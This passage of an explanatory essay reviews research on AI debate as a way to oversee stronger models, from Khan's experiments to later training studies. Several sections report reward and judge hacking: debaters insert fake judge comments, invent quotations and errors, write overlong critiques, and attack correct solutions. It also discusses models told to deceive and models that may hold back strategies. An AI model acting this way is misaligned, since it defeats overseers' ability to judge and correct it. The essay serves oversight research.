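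The experiments ran from November 2023 to January 2024, on models that developers have long since replaced. Many of the disappointing results had to do with the weakness of those models, which chose poor quotations and could not argue about hard science. Only the best of them could judge. Newer models might overcome these problems, or they might become better at defending wrong answers. Valentine wanted GPT-5, once it existed, to debate in front of GPT-4 with no hidden text, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. If GPT-4 did no better with the debates than alone, he wrote, "that would be an update against debate for me."

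## What did Khan say must be tested next, and what have later studies found?

Khan's ICML slides list three next steps: replacing the information gap with a capability gap, training the debaters by reinforcement learning, and testing debate on models that may be trying to defeat it. Each step, like each of his reasons for favouring debate, is a single line after the thank-you slide. The paper explains the limitation behind each step, and other researchers have since run experiments on all three.

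### Judges with less skill

In the 2024 experiment, the debaters only had to make up for the judge not having the text, since the model judge did well when it could read the story. People supervising a very capable system might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledged this, and their own attempts to run debates without hidden information had failed.

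In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a larger scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, mostly with judges weaker than the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. But debate clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all. Best-of-N sampling, which Khan had relied on to make debaters more persuasive, had little effect. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in Khan's experiment.

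One of their results supports Khan in his exchange with Roger. When a lone consultant argued for the answer it had picked as correct, the judge accepted that answer as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and only slightly worse at accepting right ones. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges lacked practice at weighing debates, since developers mostly train models to answer questions directly.

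Researchers have also tried other kinds of gap between debaters and judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), the debaters could use tools on school mathematics problems, but the judge could not.

In a study by Elasky and colleagues, critics helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. The judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. Whether a critic helped depended on its lead over the judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge. A large lead in solving problems was not enough. A model that solved 65% of the programming problems did not help a judge that solved 52%, while a model that solved 74% did help a judge that solved 65%.

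Where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Endorsing wrong solutions is the more useful error to remove for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to write more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The result is limited as evidence for Khan's proposal because the pairings that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the difference. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, which makes the experiment closer to asking for a second opinion than to a debate between assigned opponents.

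The benefit may also shrink as the skill gap widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate worked best at any given skill gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Human judges did better than models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest test of debate without a hidden text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft. For each of the 507 human verdicts, a non-expert chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and then chose again.

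The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed, so people's first answers across the experiments were about as accurate as guessing, or worse. After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debates corrected some of the false beliefs, which is encouraging because Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that people would side with whatever they already believed. Still, judges who are right 58% of the time on a choice between two statements would be poor supervisors on their own. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

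They also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for it.

Model judges gained much less from debate than human judges did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most other settings showed no gain comparable to the human one, and adding more model judges did not help. Part of the reason may be that these two models could already answer most of the questions, which was also a problem in Khan's failed experiments with GPT-4. The result still counts against relying on model judges, even though training needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

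### Does best-of-N stand in for training?

Khan's second next step is to train the debaters, as Irving and colleagues had intended, instead of relying on best-of-N. A forum reader was surprised that the "more persuasive" debaters had not been trained against the judge, and thought the result would generalise much less far because of this. Khan disagreed, calling best-of-N "a really good approximation of what happens under RL-finetuning" in a LessWrong reply. Valentine thought it a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but said that real training would push the debaters much harder.

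Best-of-N only selects from what a model already writes, so an argument that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.2% chance of appearing among 16 samples. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so a trick that works occasionally becomes a little more likely after each success, until the model uses it on every question. Khan's slide also lists a practical reason to train: a trained debater could write its best argument straight away, without sampling many.

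An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on the kind of hidden-story questions Khan used. It used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse arguments. Judges became more accurate after the debaters were trained.

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to preview the effects of training with less compute. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both chose their strongest responses.

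When the solver picked solutions only to please the judge, its win rate on the programming questions rose while its accuracy fell. This is judge hacking, or winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors and biases instead of by being right. Adding a critic removed the effect, but letting the critic pick its strongest critique made no measurable difference. If that held in general, much of the contest between evolving opponents would be unnecessary.

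These results partly support Khan, since choosing the best of only ten samples produced judge hacking in some cases. But Arcadia Alignment says success under best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Best-of-N treats each question separately, so it cannot show a model learning one trick that fools the judge on every question.

Wells and colleagues saw that kind of trick in 2026, when they used reinforcement learning to train debaters on competition mathematics. The solver's answers improved, and with a weak judge they ended up more accurate than after training without a critic. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Sometimes the critic agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The accuracy gain comes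 from an illustrative set of runs with one random seed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the debaters had nearly mastered the dataset before training began, which may be why the team had to limit the length of the debaters' reasoning.

### What happened when Google DeepMind trained debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, is the most thorough test of training so far. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. The training worked like this:

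1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, in the role of Alice, solves a hard mathematics problem.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads the solution and criticises it.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Training never changes this judge.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes go to Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

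The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that but soon surpassed the judge, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

At its peak, Alice solved 74.7% of new problems after debate training and 72.6% after the same training without Bob. Training on the true answers, which should be close to the best possible, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers.

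Two points is a small gain, but the difference after the peak is more important. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because developers could not tell when to stop training on questions without known answers. The evidence comes from four runs with a critic and three without.

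Debate alone did not prevent judge hacking. In early runs Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Since Alice was usually right, Bob must have been winning many debates against correct solutions. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players, but they regret that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. Khan and colleagues had also recommended strict word limits in 2024, after finding that model judges preferred longer arguments. Their link between persuasiveness and accuracy therefore comes from debates in which debaters could not win by writing more.

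Other runs suggest that the judge is a bottleneck. When the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever way it went, Bob improved slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable again, but Alice's replies relied partly on capital letters and accusations.

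The critic results in these experiments also conflict with Arcadia Alignment's. In preliminary runs, Alice did no better with a fixed critic than with none, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. A fixed critic may be enough against the ten or twenty best samples but become inadequate once training lets the solver adapt to it, though neither study tested this directly.

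### Debaters that try to deceive

Khan and colleagues said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, so testing this is Khan's third next step. The debaters in their 2024 study had all gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tends to make models honest.

This limitation also affects their main finding, that debaters argued better for correct answers than for incorrect ones. They took this as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying. A reader on LessWrong suggested that training for helpfulness may instead make models worse at arguing for the wrong side. In that case, some of the truth's advantage would come from training and would disappear with a model that lies fluently.

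Khan agreed that this was a major limitation. His team had tried a version of GPT-4 without helpfulness training, but getting it to follow the debate instructions was exceptionally hard. He wanted "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions but lack the training that makes a model reluctant to argue for something false. He said no leading lab offered access to them. On a slide, he proposed testing debate adversarially through AI control, a field he regards as a complement to alignment.

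*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a mild version of such a test. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, Alice ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The researchers also told Bob to steer a weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. Alice still learned to solve the problems, but throughout training Bob kept inventing errors that the judge believed.

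The rewards evidently outweighed the instructions, which is useful when the instruction is to deceive. But in the main runs they also outweighed Bob's standard instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early on but rarely did by the end. An instruction in a prompt is also much easier to train away than a learned goal that a model is hiding. The researchers leave that harder test to future work, so Khan's question about deceptive debaters is still mostly open.

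### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even honest debaters and a careful judge may fail against an obfuscated argument, a problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020. An obfuscated argument is a long case for a false conclusion, containing a mistake that neither debater has enough computation to find.

In the prime-counting example from 2018, Bob might be able to tell that Alice's total is wrong but not which half of the range contains the error. It would then have to guess, and it would lose if it challenged the half that Alice counted correctly. The judge can't accept a general complaint that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Khan's point that it is hard to lie to a copy of yourself doesn't help here, because Alice may have made the error unintentionally, and although the copy knows everything Alice knows, neither of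 them knows where the error is.

Khan's story debates could hardly have revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, since both debaters could search a short text for evidence. Irving has said that experiments since the original paper have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect it. In a 2023 comment, Khan welcomed work on the problem, but he has not offered a solution in his published comments.

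The leading proposal is prover–estimator debate, in which a prover breaks its case into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw, and the rewards are meant to leave the prover nothing to gain from obfuscation. The method works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion much. In *When Debate Fails*, whose subtitle calls it a study of "incentive misalignment", Guan and Hou implemented the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, on long-text questions with checkable answers.

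Prover–estimator debate is also central to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside the company that built it. Besides a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, the sketch requires human judgments that reliably reward correct answers. It also requires evidence that the models are not holding back strategies that would earn a high reward, a risk Roger had also raised. UK AISI does not yet know how to obtain that evidence.

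Even with all of this in place, the sketch supports only the claim that the system is right most of the time. It therefore covers only uses in which a few mistakes do little harm, and debate training has to continue while the system is in use.
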